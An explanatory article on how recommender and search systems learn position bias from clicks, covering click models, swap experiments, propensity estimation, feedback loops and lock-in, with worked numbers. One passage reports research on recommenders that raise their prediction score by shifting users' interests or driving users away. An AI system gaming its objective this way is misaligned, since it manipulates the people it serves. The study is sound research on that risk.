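# How recommender systems learn from position and other secondary signals instead of genuine engagement

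## Why is a click not a direct measure of interest?

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person from a collection too large to browse and sets the order in which they appear. Such systems fill social media feeds, arrange the home pages of streaming services and suggest products in online shops. Search engines do a similar job, and much of the research on the subject began there. Nearly all of these systems use what people clicked, watched or bought in the past to learn what to show them next. But people can only respond to the items the system has shown them, so a click depends both on whether an item appealed to someone and on whether it was placed where they would notice it. A model that fits clicks without separating these two effects may learn more about placement than about interest.

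### From catalogue to screen and back

Large systems usually narrow the collection in stages, as Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) describe in *Better Feeds*, a guide for platforms and policymakers. The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then retrieves candidates with a lightweight search, since there may be billions of items, too many to examine closely. A ranking model scores each candidate for this user at this moment, and the platform orders the candidates by score. Finally, it adjusts that order for other aims, such as avoiding a run of posts from one source.

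The code that X (2026) released for its For You feed shows how the feed ranks posts. Candidates come from accounts the user follows and from a similarity search over everyone else's posts. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, uses the user's history to predict the probability of fifteen actions on each post, including liking, replying, clicking, lingering and blocking the author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for blocks, mutes and reports. It then adds up the results and sorts posts by the total, using this weighted sum of predicted behaviour as its measure of relevance.

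The platform logs whether people scroll, click or leave, and the log trains the next model. Khokher, Nemirovsky and colleagues (2026) describe such a cycle in *DRanker*. On the Disney+ home page, one model scores every film and series that the retrieval stage proposes, and they retrain it frequently during the week on hundreds of millions of examples from several months of viewing. In their survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) treat the cycle as a loop in which users produce data, the data shape the model, and the model determines what users see next. One consequence they stress is that the data are observational rather than experimental, since nobody assigned items to people at random.

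Generative recommenders, a newer design, also learn from what people did with earlier recommendations. They produce the identifiers of items directly, much as a language model produces words. According to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), such models most commonly serve as the retrieval stage, with a separate ranker behind them, though some replace the whole sequence of stages. OneRec, from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, is one that replaces the whole sequence, and the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) reports that it handles 25% of requests on the company's apps.

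### What the log contains

Engineers call clicks, purchases and viewing time implicit feedback because the user never states an opinion, as she does with a star rating, which is explicit feedback. Implicit feedback is plentiful, current and cheap to collect. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, add that the person who clicks knows what she was looking for, while an expert who judges search results has to guess what people meant by a query. They still consider it severely biased to treat a click as a vote for an item and the lack of a click as a vote against it.

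Missing clicks are especially hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues note that a user may not have interacted with an item because it did not suit her or because she never knew it was there, and a record of interactions alone does not distinguish the two. Some systems are trained without this distinction. Khokher and colleagues train the Disney+ ranker using random catalogue titles as negative examples, because matching viewing records to records of what each screen displayed would have taken too many resources for a first release. Random titles were a strong baseline in their tests, but they do not show that a user saw a title and rejected it.

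An item's exposure is the chance that users see it, which depends on whether the system shows it and where. Its relevance is how well it suits a user or query, regardless of how the page displays it. The logging policy is the earlier ranking system that produced the lists users saw when they clicked, so it determined the exposure of every item in the training data. Genuine engagement is interaction that happens because the item suits the user, rather than because of its placement or presentation.

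Even genuine engagement can differ from user value, meaning what users would, on reflection, endorse having been shown. Moehring and colleagues define a similar concept, long-term user value, by people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences rather than their impulsive ones. They also observe that people comment both on posts they like and on posts they dislike, so even an attentive, freely chosen action can be hard to interpret.

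### The examination hypothesis

The standard way to formalise the problem comes from search advertising. Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno (2007), in *Predicting Clicks*, wanted to estimate how often people would click on a new ad, and they had to allow for the fact that ads low on the page get fewer looks. They split the probability of a click into two factors, which later work usually writes as:

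P(click) = P(position examined) × P(item relevant)

Craswell, Zoeter and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, took up the idea in a study that altered the rankings of a major search engine to see how clicks changed. Researchers now call the idea the examination hypothesis and the first factor the examination propensity. Richardson and colleagues defined the second factor as the probability of a click once the user has seen the ad, so "relevance" in this formula covers whatever makes a person who has looked at an item click on it, including an enticing title. A "click" can also stand for any action the designers want, as *Position bias in features* (2024) notes, so the same formula applies to purchases and plays.

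The product rests on three strong assumptions: users click only on items they have looked at, a user who has looked at an item is equally likely to click it at any position, and whether she looks depends only on the position, not on the item or its neighbours. The first is hard to dispute, apart from accidental taps, but the other two fail in known ways. The second fails because users tend to believe that a system puts good things first, so they click on high-ranked items more readily than the items deserve, an effect known as trust bias. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) lists it among the influences on clicks in web search, along with position and the surrounding items. The third fails because, for example, somebody who finds a good answer at rank 2 may never reach rank 5. *Micro-Browsing Models for Search Snippets* (2018) describes more elaborate models,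 some of which let the chance of looking depend on which earlier results the user clicked, and others also on how relevant those results were.

X's ranker scores each post without reference to the other candidates, which keeps the scores consistent and lets the system store them for reuse. But it learns from clicks made on screens where posts competed for attention, so whether a user clicked on a post could also depend on the posts around it.

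Still, the simple version is enough to show the trouble. Suppose a system displays item A at rank 1, where 80% of users look, and item B at rank 5, where 20% look. Of the people who look at A, 20% find it relevant and click. Of the people who look at B, half do. These numbers are invented, and how steeply attention falls on real pages is a matter for experiment. For every 1,000 displays of each item they give:

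| | Item A, at rank 1 | Item B, at rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Look and click | 160 | 100 |
| Look and pass on | 640 | 100 |
| Never look | 200 | 800 |

Item A, shown at rank 1, has a click rate of 16%, and item B, shown at rank 5, has a click rate of 10%. A model that learns from raw clicks without adjusting for position ranks A first, although B is two and a half times as relevant. This order also produces fewer clicks. If each item is shown 1,000 times, the current order gets 260 clicks. Swapping the items would get 440, with 400 for B at rank 1 and 40 for A at rank 5.

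More data of the same kind would not help. With a million displays, the model would estimate the two click rates, 16% and 10%, more precisely, and it would be more confident in the same wrong conclusion. Chen and colleagues point out that when training data come from a skewed distribution, a gap between the learned model and the best one can remain however large the training set grows. Non-clicks are misleading too. Of the 900 people who did not click on B, 800 never looked at it, so their not clicking is not evidence about their interest in B. The same is true of 200 of the 840 people who did not click on A.

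Anyone who knew the examination probabilities could recover relevance by dividing the click rates by them. A's relevance is 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2, and B's is 0.10 / 0.2 = 0.5. Inverse propensity scoring builds on this arithmetic by weighting each click by one over the probability that users examined its position. But a click log records only the click rates of 16% and 10%, not the examination probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If half of all users had looked at rank 5, the same 10% would imply a relevance of 0.2 for B, and the two items would tie. Richardson and colleagues suggested resolving this by showing people the same ad at various positions on the page and comparing the results.

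Evaluation can miss the error as well. A common score for a ranked list is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). It is calculated by dividing each item's relevance by a discount that grows with rank (commonly the base-2 logarithm of one plus the rank), adding up the results, and dividing the sum by the highest sum that any ordering of the same items could reach. The best order therefore scores 1. For a list of just A and B, with relevance 0.2 and 0.5, the sum is 0.2 + 0.5/1.585, or about 0.515, with A first and about 0.626 with B first. Putting A first is the wrong order, and it scores 0.82. When nobody has judged the items separately, the click rates of 16% and 10% have to be used as relevance. A first then becomes the ideal order, and the same list scores 1.

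### What it means to exploit a signal

People say that a recommender, or somebody using one, "exploits" position or popularity, and they can mean quite different things by it.

A model that ranks A above B because top-ranked items get clicks is relying on a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. Here the model uses position as a proxy signal, a measurable quantity that takes the place of relevance. No adversary is involved, and nobody intended it. Good test scores don't rule out a shortcut. Early versions of the Disney+ ranker had strong precision and recall on stored data, but when Khokher and colleagues inspected the output, they found that the ranker recommended a small set of popular titles to nearly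 every profile.

Outsiders can also exploit a system to gain exposure. Moehring and colleagues mention creators who urge their followers to like a post or send a message because they think the ranking algorithm rewards it, and retailers who offer contest entries in return for reviews or reshares. The creators may be wrong about the algorithm, but where they are right, the model is relying on a signal that people can produce without improving the item. This kind of exploitation depends on such shortcuts, but it also requires someone with a motive, so a model may rely on a shortcut for years before anyone takes advantage of it.

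A recommender system can also raise its score by changing its users or its data. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because its predictions improve, or because its recommendations alter people's interests or drive some people away, so that the remaining users are easier to predict. They call this kind of change auto-induced distributional shift.

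The evidence from Krueger and colleagues comes from toy environments. In one, a learner must guess two random numbers that average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But a guess above 0.5 for one number makes the other less variable afterwards, which lowers future error. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, stuck to the intended solution of guessing zero. Population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best, could produce learners that guessed high. In a simulated news recommender, the same method led to earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests, although the researchers had built some drift into the simulation.

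The distinction Krueger and colleagues draw also matters for position, because any recommender that retrains on its own logs changes its future data. Today's ranking determines which items users see tomorrow, so item A stays on top and keeps collecting clicks, whether or not this makes anybody's clicks easier to predict. The system exploits this change, in their sense, only if the training procedure favours models that cause the change because it improves their score.

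## How much does position alone change what people click?

The first item on a page usually gets the most clicks, but the ranking system put it there because it predicted that people would want it. Measuring the effect of position alone requires moving the item without changing it and counting the clicks again, which researchers have done on search engines, a travel site and a music service. In a recent experiment on Google, the first result lost more than 40% of its clicks when it moved down one place.

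### Swapping results on a live page

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measures how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging its page, a question at the centre of the European Commission's antitrust case against Google's shopping service. The researchers did not control Google's ranking code, so they wrote a browser extension that could alter the page in about 40 milliseconds, before the results appeared. Eighty-five volunteers used it during their ordinary searches over five months from September 2023. For each query, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, hid the ads and shopping boxes, or combined hiding with a swap.

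The cleaned data contained 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google. Google's first result got 43% of clicks when the extension left it in place and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second. Swapping it with the third result lowered its share by 27 percentage points, well over half. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it dropped to third. On average, whichever result was on top got the most clicks. Relevance still mattered, since Google's original first result got more clicks in the top position than other results did when the extension moved them there.

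Ads and boxes on the page add to the effect. On the roughly 3% of searches where Google displayed a shopping box, the first result lost 66% of its clicks when it moved down one place and also had to compete with ads and boxes. The volunteers were recruited through personal contact, so they may not be typical searchers. But Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the Commission reported an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in the UK.

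Ads seem to lose less when they move down a slot. *Performative Power* (2022) discusses a study by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who estimated the effect of an ad's slot without randomising it, by comparing ads just either side of a cut-off. An ad in the top slot got 0.0048 more clicks per display than it would have in the second slot, where the average was 0.0233. That is a 21% gain for moving up, or a loss of about 17% for moving down.

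### Clicks and bookings on Expedia

*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) examined both clicks and bookings using an experiment at the travel site Expedia, which showed some people its usual hotel ranking and others a list in random order. The data cover 166,036 searches over eight months. In the random lists, a hotel's position was unrelated to its quality, so any link between position and clicks had to come from position itself. Position affected which hotels people clicked on, but once they had clicked on a hotel, its position made no difference to whether they booked it.

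Under Expedia's own ranking, the booking rate among people who clicked varied with position. Ursu attributes this to the ranking placing better-suited hotels higher, which makes people who click on them more likely to book. Anyone using ordinary logs could have mistaken this for an effect of position. The same mistake can inflate estimates of how large the position effect is. Using the random lists and a model of how people search, Ursu estimated the average effect at $2.64, while estimates from earlier hotel studies without random order ran as high as $35.

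Position also biases bookings as a training signal, because in this model people book a hotel only after opening its page. At least for hotels, position does not seem to change people's minds after they have read the details. So if the top hotel gets twice as many clicks as an equally good hotel further down, it will get twice as many bookings too.

### Looking less, stopping early or trusting the order

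Under the plain examination hypothesis, position affects only whether people look at an item. An item that moves from rank 1 to rank 2 should therefore lose the same fraction of its clicks, whatever it is and whatever takes its place. Two other accounts of user behaviour predict that this fraction varies.

The cascade model assumes that a user reads from the top, decides on each result in turn, and leaves after the first click. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, write the probability of a click on result i as:

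P(click on i) = r_i × (1 − r_1) × (1 − r_2) × … × (1 − r_(i−1))

Here r is the probability that a user who reaches a result clicks on it. The formula has no separate term for position, so rank matters only because some users stop before reaching the lower results. Suppose one result has an r of 0.5 and another has an r of 0.2. The stronger result gets clicks from 50% of users when it ranks first and 40% when it ranks second, so it loses a fifth of its clicks. The weaker one drops from 20% to 10%, losing half. The loss from ranking second depends on how good the result above is, which the examination hypothesis rules out.

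Craswell and colleagues used their experiment with altered rankings to test four explanations of why position affects clicks. Two simple explanations, that attention fades with rank and that some users click the first result whatever it is, fitted the data poorly. The cascade model best explained clicks at the top ranks.

The cascade model is too strict because it doesn't allow for someone who clicks on a result, is disappointed and comes back for another. Chapelle and Zhang loosened it by adding a probability that the clicked page satisfies the user and a probability that an unsatisfied user reads on. They tested the models on 58 million search sessions from the UK by predicting how often people would click on a result in first place from its clicks in other positions. Their version predicted this better than the strict cascade and the position-only models, and it did best with the probability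 of reading on set at 90%. When people search for a particular website, clicks fall off very quickly with rank. Chapelle and Zhang argue that this happens because the top result is usually excellent and people leave, so there is no need to assume that people pay attention differently in these searches.

Trust bias affects the decision to click rather than to look, so the top result should keep an advantage even among users who have read the second. The main evidence comes from *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), which recorded the eye movements of Cornell undergraduates as they answered ten questions using Google. In the first phase, with 29 usable recordings, students looked at the top two results almost equally often but clicked the first much more.

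In the second phase, with 16 usable recordings, each student got Google's normal order, the same list with the top two results swapped, or the whole list reversed. None of them suspected any tampering. Separate judges rated how promising each result's summary looked. These are the numbers of results pages on which a student clicked on just one of the top two:

| Order | More promising summary | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
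|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

The better summary nearly always won when it was placed first and usually lost when it was placed second, which suggests that order influenced the choice. The difference is statistically significant in both conditions (p = 0.003), although the counts are small.

Joachims and colleagues conjecture that the students trusted Google's ordering, but many may have taken the first result that seemed good enough, as in the cascade model. In the first phase, when students clicked on the top result, they had looked at the second one beforehand only 57% of the time. Isolating the effect of trust would require counting only the choices of students who had read both summaries before clicking.

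The results from the reversed lists can also be interpreted in more than one way. Students responded to quality, since the average position of their clicks moved down the page from 2.66 to 4.03. But they also clicked on worse results, with an average quality rank of 2.45 among the results on the page, compared with 2.10 in the normal order. Joachims and colleagues take this as evidence that a click depends on the quality of the surrounding results. However, the plain examination hypothesis also predicts a decline in the quality of clicked results, because reversing the list puts the worst results where people look most.

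Expedia's listings provide a test in which trust should play little part. The site sometimes inserts an ad for an unnamed hotel at a discount, which pushes the hotels below it further down the page. Ursu found that people were less likely to click on a hotel when one of these ads had pushed it down. The ad gave them no reason to think less of the hotel, so she concludes that position affects clicks through the effort of searching. Trust may still add to this effect on a search engine that people have relied on for years.

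### Estimating how often people look

To correct clicks for position, a designer needs only the relative examination propensities. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2018) explains that multiplying every propensity by the same constant does not change what the correction methods learn. The designer therefore needs to find p_k/p_1, the propensity of rank k relative to rank 1.

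The simplest method is to shuffle the whole list at random. Every position then gets the same mix of items, so the ratio between the click rates at two positions is the ratio between their propensities. This method assumes that clicks follow the product formula, but it needs no model of relevance. However, users get a list in no useful order, and *How to Measure and Mitigate Position Bias*, a practitioner's guide, calls the approach usually too costly or out of the question. According to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, even a milder experiment on Bing, part of the Google case, stopped after a week because of its effect on the quality of the results.

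#### A swap in numbers

Swapping just two results does less damage. For a random share of searches, the system exchanges the result at rank 1 with the one at rank k. Suppose it does this with ranks 1 and 5 in half of 10,000 searches. As in the earlier example, 80% of users look at rank 1 and 20% look at rank 5, but the experimenters do not know this. Results that the ranker puts first have an average relevance of 0.3, and results that it puts fifth have an average relevance of 0.15. The experimenters would count these clicks, give or take chance:

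| | Clicks at rank 1 | Clicks at rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker's first choice, 5,000 searches at each rank | 1,200 | 300 |
| Ranker's fifth choice, 5,000 searches at each rank | 600 | 150 |

The ranker's first choice gets 300 clicks at rank 5 and 1,200 at rank 1, so p_5/p_1 is 300/1,200, or 0.25. Relevance cancels out because the same kind of result appears at both ranks. Without the swaps, the experimenters would have had only the normal order, with 150 clicks at rank 5 and 1,200 at rank 1. That ratio is 0.125, which makes the drop in attention look twice as steep as it is.

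The estimate of 0.25 is enough to compare items A and B from the previous section. Dividing B's 10% click rate at rank 5 by 0.25 gives an equivalent rate of 40% at rank 1, well above A's 16%.

The ranker's fifth choice gives a second estimate, 150/600, which is also 0.25. The two should agree under the examination hypothesis. If they differ by more than chance allows, something other than looking is affecting clicks, such as trust or early stopping. A swap measures the change in clicks whatever its cause, so "examination" in such an estimate can include a good deal besides looking. For example, the browser-extension results imply a propensity of 24/43, or 0.56, for Google's second place relative to its first, yet the students in the eye-tracking study looked at both almost equally often.

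The table also shows that swapping results hurts users, since the two results get 900 clicks in the swapped searches and 1,350 in the normal ones. Swapping neighbouring results hurts them less, and one can multiply the ratios to estimate the effect at lower ranks. On Google, the first result kept 56% of its clicks when moved to second place, and the second result kept 61% when moved to third. Multiplying the two gives 34% for third place relative to first, which is fairly close to the 37% (16/43) found by swapping first and third directly.

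Even swapping neighbouring items can reduce engagement. When Ruffini, Bellini and colleagues (2022) did this at random on Amazon Music's home page, in *Modeling Position Bias Ranking for Streaming Media Services*, listening time was 2.7% lower and the click rate 2.1% lower than in ordinary traffic. Low ranks also get so few clicks that a precise estimate may take too long. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes a team that assumed position caused half of the difference in contact rates between neighbouring positions. The team calculated that it could not measure the bias between neighbours deep in the results within a reasonable time.

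#### Using rankers that already disagree

Many companies run several rankers at once to compare them, and these often put the same item in different places. If chance decides which ranker handles a search, it also decides where the item appears, just as in a swap. Agarwal and colleagues call using this data "intervention harvesting." For any two ranks, they collect the pairs of query and item that one ranker would put at one rank and another ranker would put at the other. They divide each click by the number of searches assigned to rankers that put the item at the rank where it was clicked, so that a busier ranker does not distort the comparison. They then combine the evidence from every pair of ranks in a single fit.

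The method does not change what users see. It still relies on the product formula, and it requires every ranker to get the same mix of searches. A random comparison test guarantees this, but logs from successive versions of a ranker may not meet the requirement, because people search for different things in December than in June.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the method against swaps on the full-text search engine of the arXiv preprint archive, using about 53,000 queries and three rankers. All three put a document at the same rank only 7% of the time, which left many differences in rank to compare. The harvested estimates mostly fell within the margin of error of the swap estimates and were more precise. On Google Drive's search, two rankers returned the same top five for 75% of queries, but with 877,689 queries the harvested estimates still came close to those from swaps.

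Ruffini and colleagues had a single ranker, which randomly varied its order to learn about less familiar items. They adapted intervention harvesting to use the probability that the ranker would place each item at each rank. This requires the system to know those probabilities, but it adds no disruption beyond the existing exploration. In simulated data, where they knew the true propensities, the adapted method had an average error of 0.008, about the same as for swaps. The original method had an error of 0.18, much worse than the results from arXiv and Google Drive would suggest. This may be because the simulation treated two random swapping schemes as two rankers, while the original method was designed for rankers that each give an item a definite place.

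#### Inferring attention from the log

Expectation maximisation (EM) needs no experiment at all. It starts with a guess at every propensity and every item's relevance. For each display without a click, it then works out how likely it is that the user looked:

P(looked | no click) = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

With a propensity p of 0.2 and a relevance r of 0.5, the probability that a user looked at an item they didn't click is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. The algorithm uses these probabilities to fill in the missing record of who looked, re-estimates p and r from the completed record, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

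EM doesn't make results worse for users, but it needs a log in which items have appeared in different positions, as Chapelle and Zhang require. If item B has only ever appeared at rank 5, EM keeps any starting guess that fits B's 10% click rate, even if the guess is wrong. In personal search, where queries seldom repeat, engineers instead predict relevance from features of the query and the item. Agarwal and colleagues object that an accurate model of relevance is as hard to build as the ranker itself, and that a poor one distorts the propensities.

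The tests support their concern about EM. On Google Drive, EM's estimates were far from those obtained by swapping, though closer than raw click rates. In the simulation by Ruffini and colleagues, EM had an average error of 0.30, the largest of the four methods. On eight sets of recommendations from Amazon Music's home page, its estimates differed from the swap estimates by an average of 0.34, compared with 0.07 for the adapted harvesting method. There is little reason to rely on EM when a system already has some randomness.

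### Carousels, grids and feeds

Attention falls unevenly even on a ten-result search page, where the order is clear. Joachims and colleagues found that it dropped sharply after about the sixth result, where students had to scroll. Those who scrolled spread their attention more evenly over the remaining results.

Such a break comes much earlier in carousels, the rows of items on streaming home pages. A row on Amazon Music shows only two or three items until the user swipes, though it may hold many more. The difference between the third and fourth places can therefore matter more than the difference between the first and second. This depends on the width of the screen, so propensities measured on one device may not apply to another.

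In a grid, such as a page of stacked rows, each item has a row and a column. People can read the page in different orders, so the cascade model needs an extra assumption about which order they follow. The examination hypothesis is easier to adapt, with one propensity for each cell, but there are more propensities to estimate and fewer clicks for each. *How to Measure and Mitigate Position Bias* suggests using titles that appear in two rows at once, such as a film that is third under "Popular" and first under "Trending". This comparison doesn't make the page worse for users, but the rows also differ in their headings and how far down the page they are, and either could account for the difference in clicks.

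In short-video feeds, a post takes up most of a phone's screen, so the platform can tell from scrolling whether somebody saw it (Jeunen, 2023, *A Probabilistic Position Bias Model for Short-Video Recommendation Feeds*). People also usually keep scrolling after they like a post, whereas a searcher often leaves once she has found an answer. The main question is how far down people scroll. Jeunen assumes that each person has a scrolling budget, the number of posts she is willing to scroll through, so the chance that she sees the post at rank r is the chance that her budget is at least r.

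Jeunen draws each person's budget, the number of items they will view, from a distribution in which most people stop early and a few go on for a long time. One parameter, which can vary with the person and the context, sets how quickly they drop out. When the parameter is 1, the chance of seeing rank r is 1/r, or 20% at rank 5. When it is 2, the chance is 2/(r(r + 1)), or about 7% at rank 5. The usual nDCG discount, read as a probability of looking, would give 39%. On data from a large social media platform, Jeunen's model matched actual exposure more closely than the existing curves did. But it leaves out what people have already seen, so if a run of dull videos drives someone away, the model treats that person as having started with a small budget.

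## How does a model come to learn position, and why does retraining reinforce it?

A ranking model can learn position from a direct position input, from counts of past clicks, or from the item features that an earlier ranker used to decide placement. If engineers delete the position input, the model can still learn position from the other two. It then ranks items partly by where they were placed before, users click more on items placed higher, and those clicks train the next version.

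### How position gets into a model

Some models receive the display position of each logged item as an input. Position predicts clicks well, so training gives it a large weight. When the model ranks a new set of candidates, they have no positions yet, so engineers must supply a value. If they supply each item's most recent position, items that were at the top get a bonus. If they supply the same value for every item, the bonus is equal and doesn't affect the order, at least in a model that simply adds it to the rest of the score. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers at the online fashion retailer Zalando include position in training so that they can correct for its influence in this way.

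Past clicks are harder to deal with because a click count doesn't separate the clicks due to placement from the rest. Many rankers use an item's record, such as its click rate over the last week or its total purchases. An item that spent the week at rank 1 has a better record than an equally good item that spent it at rank 5. A model can also learn this effect of position without using counts as inputs. Many recommenders learn a list of numbers for each item, called an embedding, and training adjusts those numbers to fit the clicks the item received. Extra clicks from a good position push the embedding towards predicting more clicks.

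Features that the old ranker used to place items can mislead a new model, even about items with no click history. Suppose a shop's old ranker always put the shop's own brand at rank 1, where everyone looks, and other brands at rank 2, where half of users look. Both have a relevance of 0.3, so per 1,000 displays, own-brand products get 300 clicks and the others get 150. A new model that knows each product's brand, but not its position or click history, learns to rate own-brand products as twice as appealing. It will give the same advantage to a new own-brand product that no one has clicked yet.

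Deleting the position input does not fix this, and it removes the one input that could have explained the difference. If the old ranker had sometimes put other brands first, a model with access to position could have learned that the extra clicks came from being ranked first. Without position, the model attributes them to whatever was most common among top-ranked items. Real rankers use hundreds of features, and each one that influenced the old order carries some information about position. A new model with the same features can, in effect, infer where each item was ranked. Dzhoha and colleagues kept their position input in a small separate branch of the model because they worried about its correlation with other features.

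### The loop in numbers

Take two items again, with simpler numbers than before. Item A is at rank 1, where every user looks, and has a relevance of 0.3. Item B is at rank 2, where half of users look, and has a relevance of 0.5. These are the clicks per 1,000 displays in each order:

| | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on A | 300 | 150 |
| Clicks on B | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 550 | 650 |

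A ranker that sorts by clicks leaves A on top because A got 300 clicks and B got 250. The next 1,000 displays give the same result, as does every later round. If B had started on top, it would have stayed there too, with 500 clicks to A's 150. The ranker therefore keeps whichever order it started with, even though putting A first yields 100 fewer clicks per 1,000 displays than putting B first.

The general condition follows from the examination hypothesis. Let A be at rank i and B at a lower rank j, with examination propensities p_i and p_j and relevances r_A and r_B. A keeps its place as long as it has the higher click rate:

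p_i × r_A > p_j × r_B

Dividing both sides by p_j × r_A gives:

r_B / r_A < p_i / p_j

A better item therefore stays below a worse one whenever the ratio of their relevances is smaller than the ratio of their examination propensities. Here the relevance ratio is 1.67 and the propensity ratio is 2, so B stays below A. B would need a relevance above 0.6 to overtake A. Google does not sort by raw clicks, but if it did, the browser-extension experiment suggests that a second-place result would need to be about 1.8 times as relevant as the first to overtake it, and a third-place result about 2.7 times.

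An item needs a smaller advantage in relevance to move up when it is further down the list, where neighbouring positions get similar amounts of attention. Suppose that a page has ten items, that the chance of a user looking at rank r is 1/r, and that the item at rank 10 is 1.6 times as relevant as each of the others. A ranker that re-sorts by the latest click rates moves it to rank 7, then to 5, 4, 3 and 2. It stops there because it would have to be more than twice as relevant as the top item to pass it. The best item never reaches the top, although a log of its steady rise would look like a healthy system at work.

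Items that the system does not display are worse off. Their examination propensity is zero, so they get no clicks, however relevant they are. A ranker that relies on past clicks therefore has no evidence that leaving them out was a mistake.

### Early luck

The averages in the table don't show the role of chance, which matters most when an item has few clicks. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking with Popularity Bias*, analyse the simplest case, in which two items are equally good and the ranker puts the one with more past selections first. Each user picks the top item with probability p or the lower one with a smaller probability q, so the leader's margin rises by one with probability p and falls by one with probability q. If the leader is one click ahead, the chance that its margin ever falls to zero is q/p. If users pick the top item twice as often as the lower one, half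 of all one-click leads last forever, and a ten-click lead has less than one chance in a thousand of ever disappearing.

The order therefore eventually stops changing, although neither item deserved to rank higher. In simulations where quality did affect users' choices, Tennenholtz and colleagues found that this kind of ranker sometimes settled on good items and sometimes on poor ones, depending on the first few selections.

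The same reasoning applies to A and B. If clicks on the two are independent, 22.5% of users click only on A, which extends its lead, and 17.5% click only on B, which shrinks it. Once A leads by 50 clicks, which takes about 1,000 displays, B's chance of ever catching up is about three or four in a million. But if both items had started with no clicks and the ranker had re-sorted after every user, B would have had a 78% chance of taking first place at some point. Lock-in is therefore much more likely when a good item arrives after another is established.

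### Songs and stories in parallel worlds

Nobody can rerun a real platform's history to see whether the same items would succeed again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a small market where they could do this. Their Music Lab website let 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site popular with teenagers, listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

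The website randomly assigned a fifth of visitors to an independent group that saw no information about other people's choices. It divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where visitors saw how often others in their world had downloaded each song. All worlds began with zero downloads and had the same songs and the same kind of visitors, so any large differences between worlds had to come from how people's choices built on one another.

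The researchers ran this design twice. In the first experiment, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in a grid in a different random order for each visitor, so earlier downloads affected the displayed counts but not the placement. In the second, with 7,192 people, the worlds listed songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. The second setup is the click-sorting ranker from the example, except that it also shows the counts.

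In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. It was also less predictable: a song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its success in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

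Music Lab is good evidence that feedback can separate success from quality, but weaker evidence about position, mainly because people in the second experiment saw the download counts and the popularity order together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. That experiment also changed the layout at the same time as the order, and its visitors were 74% female, compared with 36% in the first, though the researchers doubt that the change in audience mattered much.

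For *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, Hogg and Lerman (2014) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to recommend interesting items from a list of 100 science stories. One group saw the stories in random order without vote counts. From this group's votes, they separately estimated the chance that people would look at each position and the appeal of each story, using the same product formula as the examination hypothesis. A story at the top got about five times as much attention as one in the middle, and the most appealing story was about five times as appealing as the least. Other groups also saw vote counts, which affected a story's popularity about half as much as position and content did. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers had found that order alone could produce much of the inequality and unpredictability that others had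 attributed to social influence.

A later experiment tested whether a better ranking rule could tame the loop. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, showed ten science stories to 1,621 volunteers in 16 worlds of about 100 people each. Each person opened one story and decided whether to recommend it. Popularity order sorted stories by their number of recommendations. Quality order sorted them by recommendations per opening, which takes out much of the advantage of being seen. In some worlds, a bar next to each story showed how popular it was. The Gini coefficient in this table measures inequality, with 0 meaning that every story did equally well and values near 1 meaning that one story took almost everything:

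| Order | Popularity bars | Gini coefficient | Top story's share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Yes | 0.57 | 50% |
| Quality | Yes | 0.52 | 35% |
| Quality | No | 0.45 | 27% |
| Random | No | 0.35 | 19% |

A different story won in each of the four popularity-ordered worlds. In two of them, the winner was a low-quality story that had been the first to receive a recommendation. This is the lock-in shown in the arithmetic, with a single early vote deciding the outcome. In the quality-ordered worlds with bars, the same two good stories ranked highest every time.

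Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that unpredictability comes from the ranking rule rather than from social influence. The result is encouraging, but the comparison favours the quality order. They estimated quality by pooling data from all 16 worlds, so every quality-ordered world had the same ranking at any given moment, while each popularity-ordered world was ranked using only its own hundred or so visitors. Some of the agreement between the quality-ordered worlds therefore came from pooling the data, which a real platform can't do because it has only one world to learn from.

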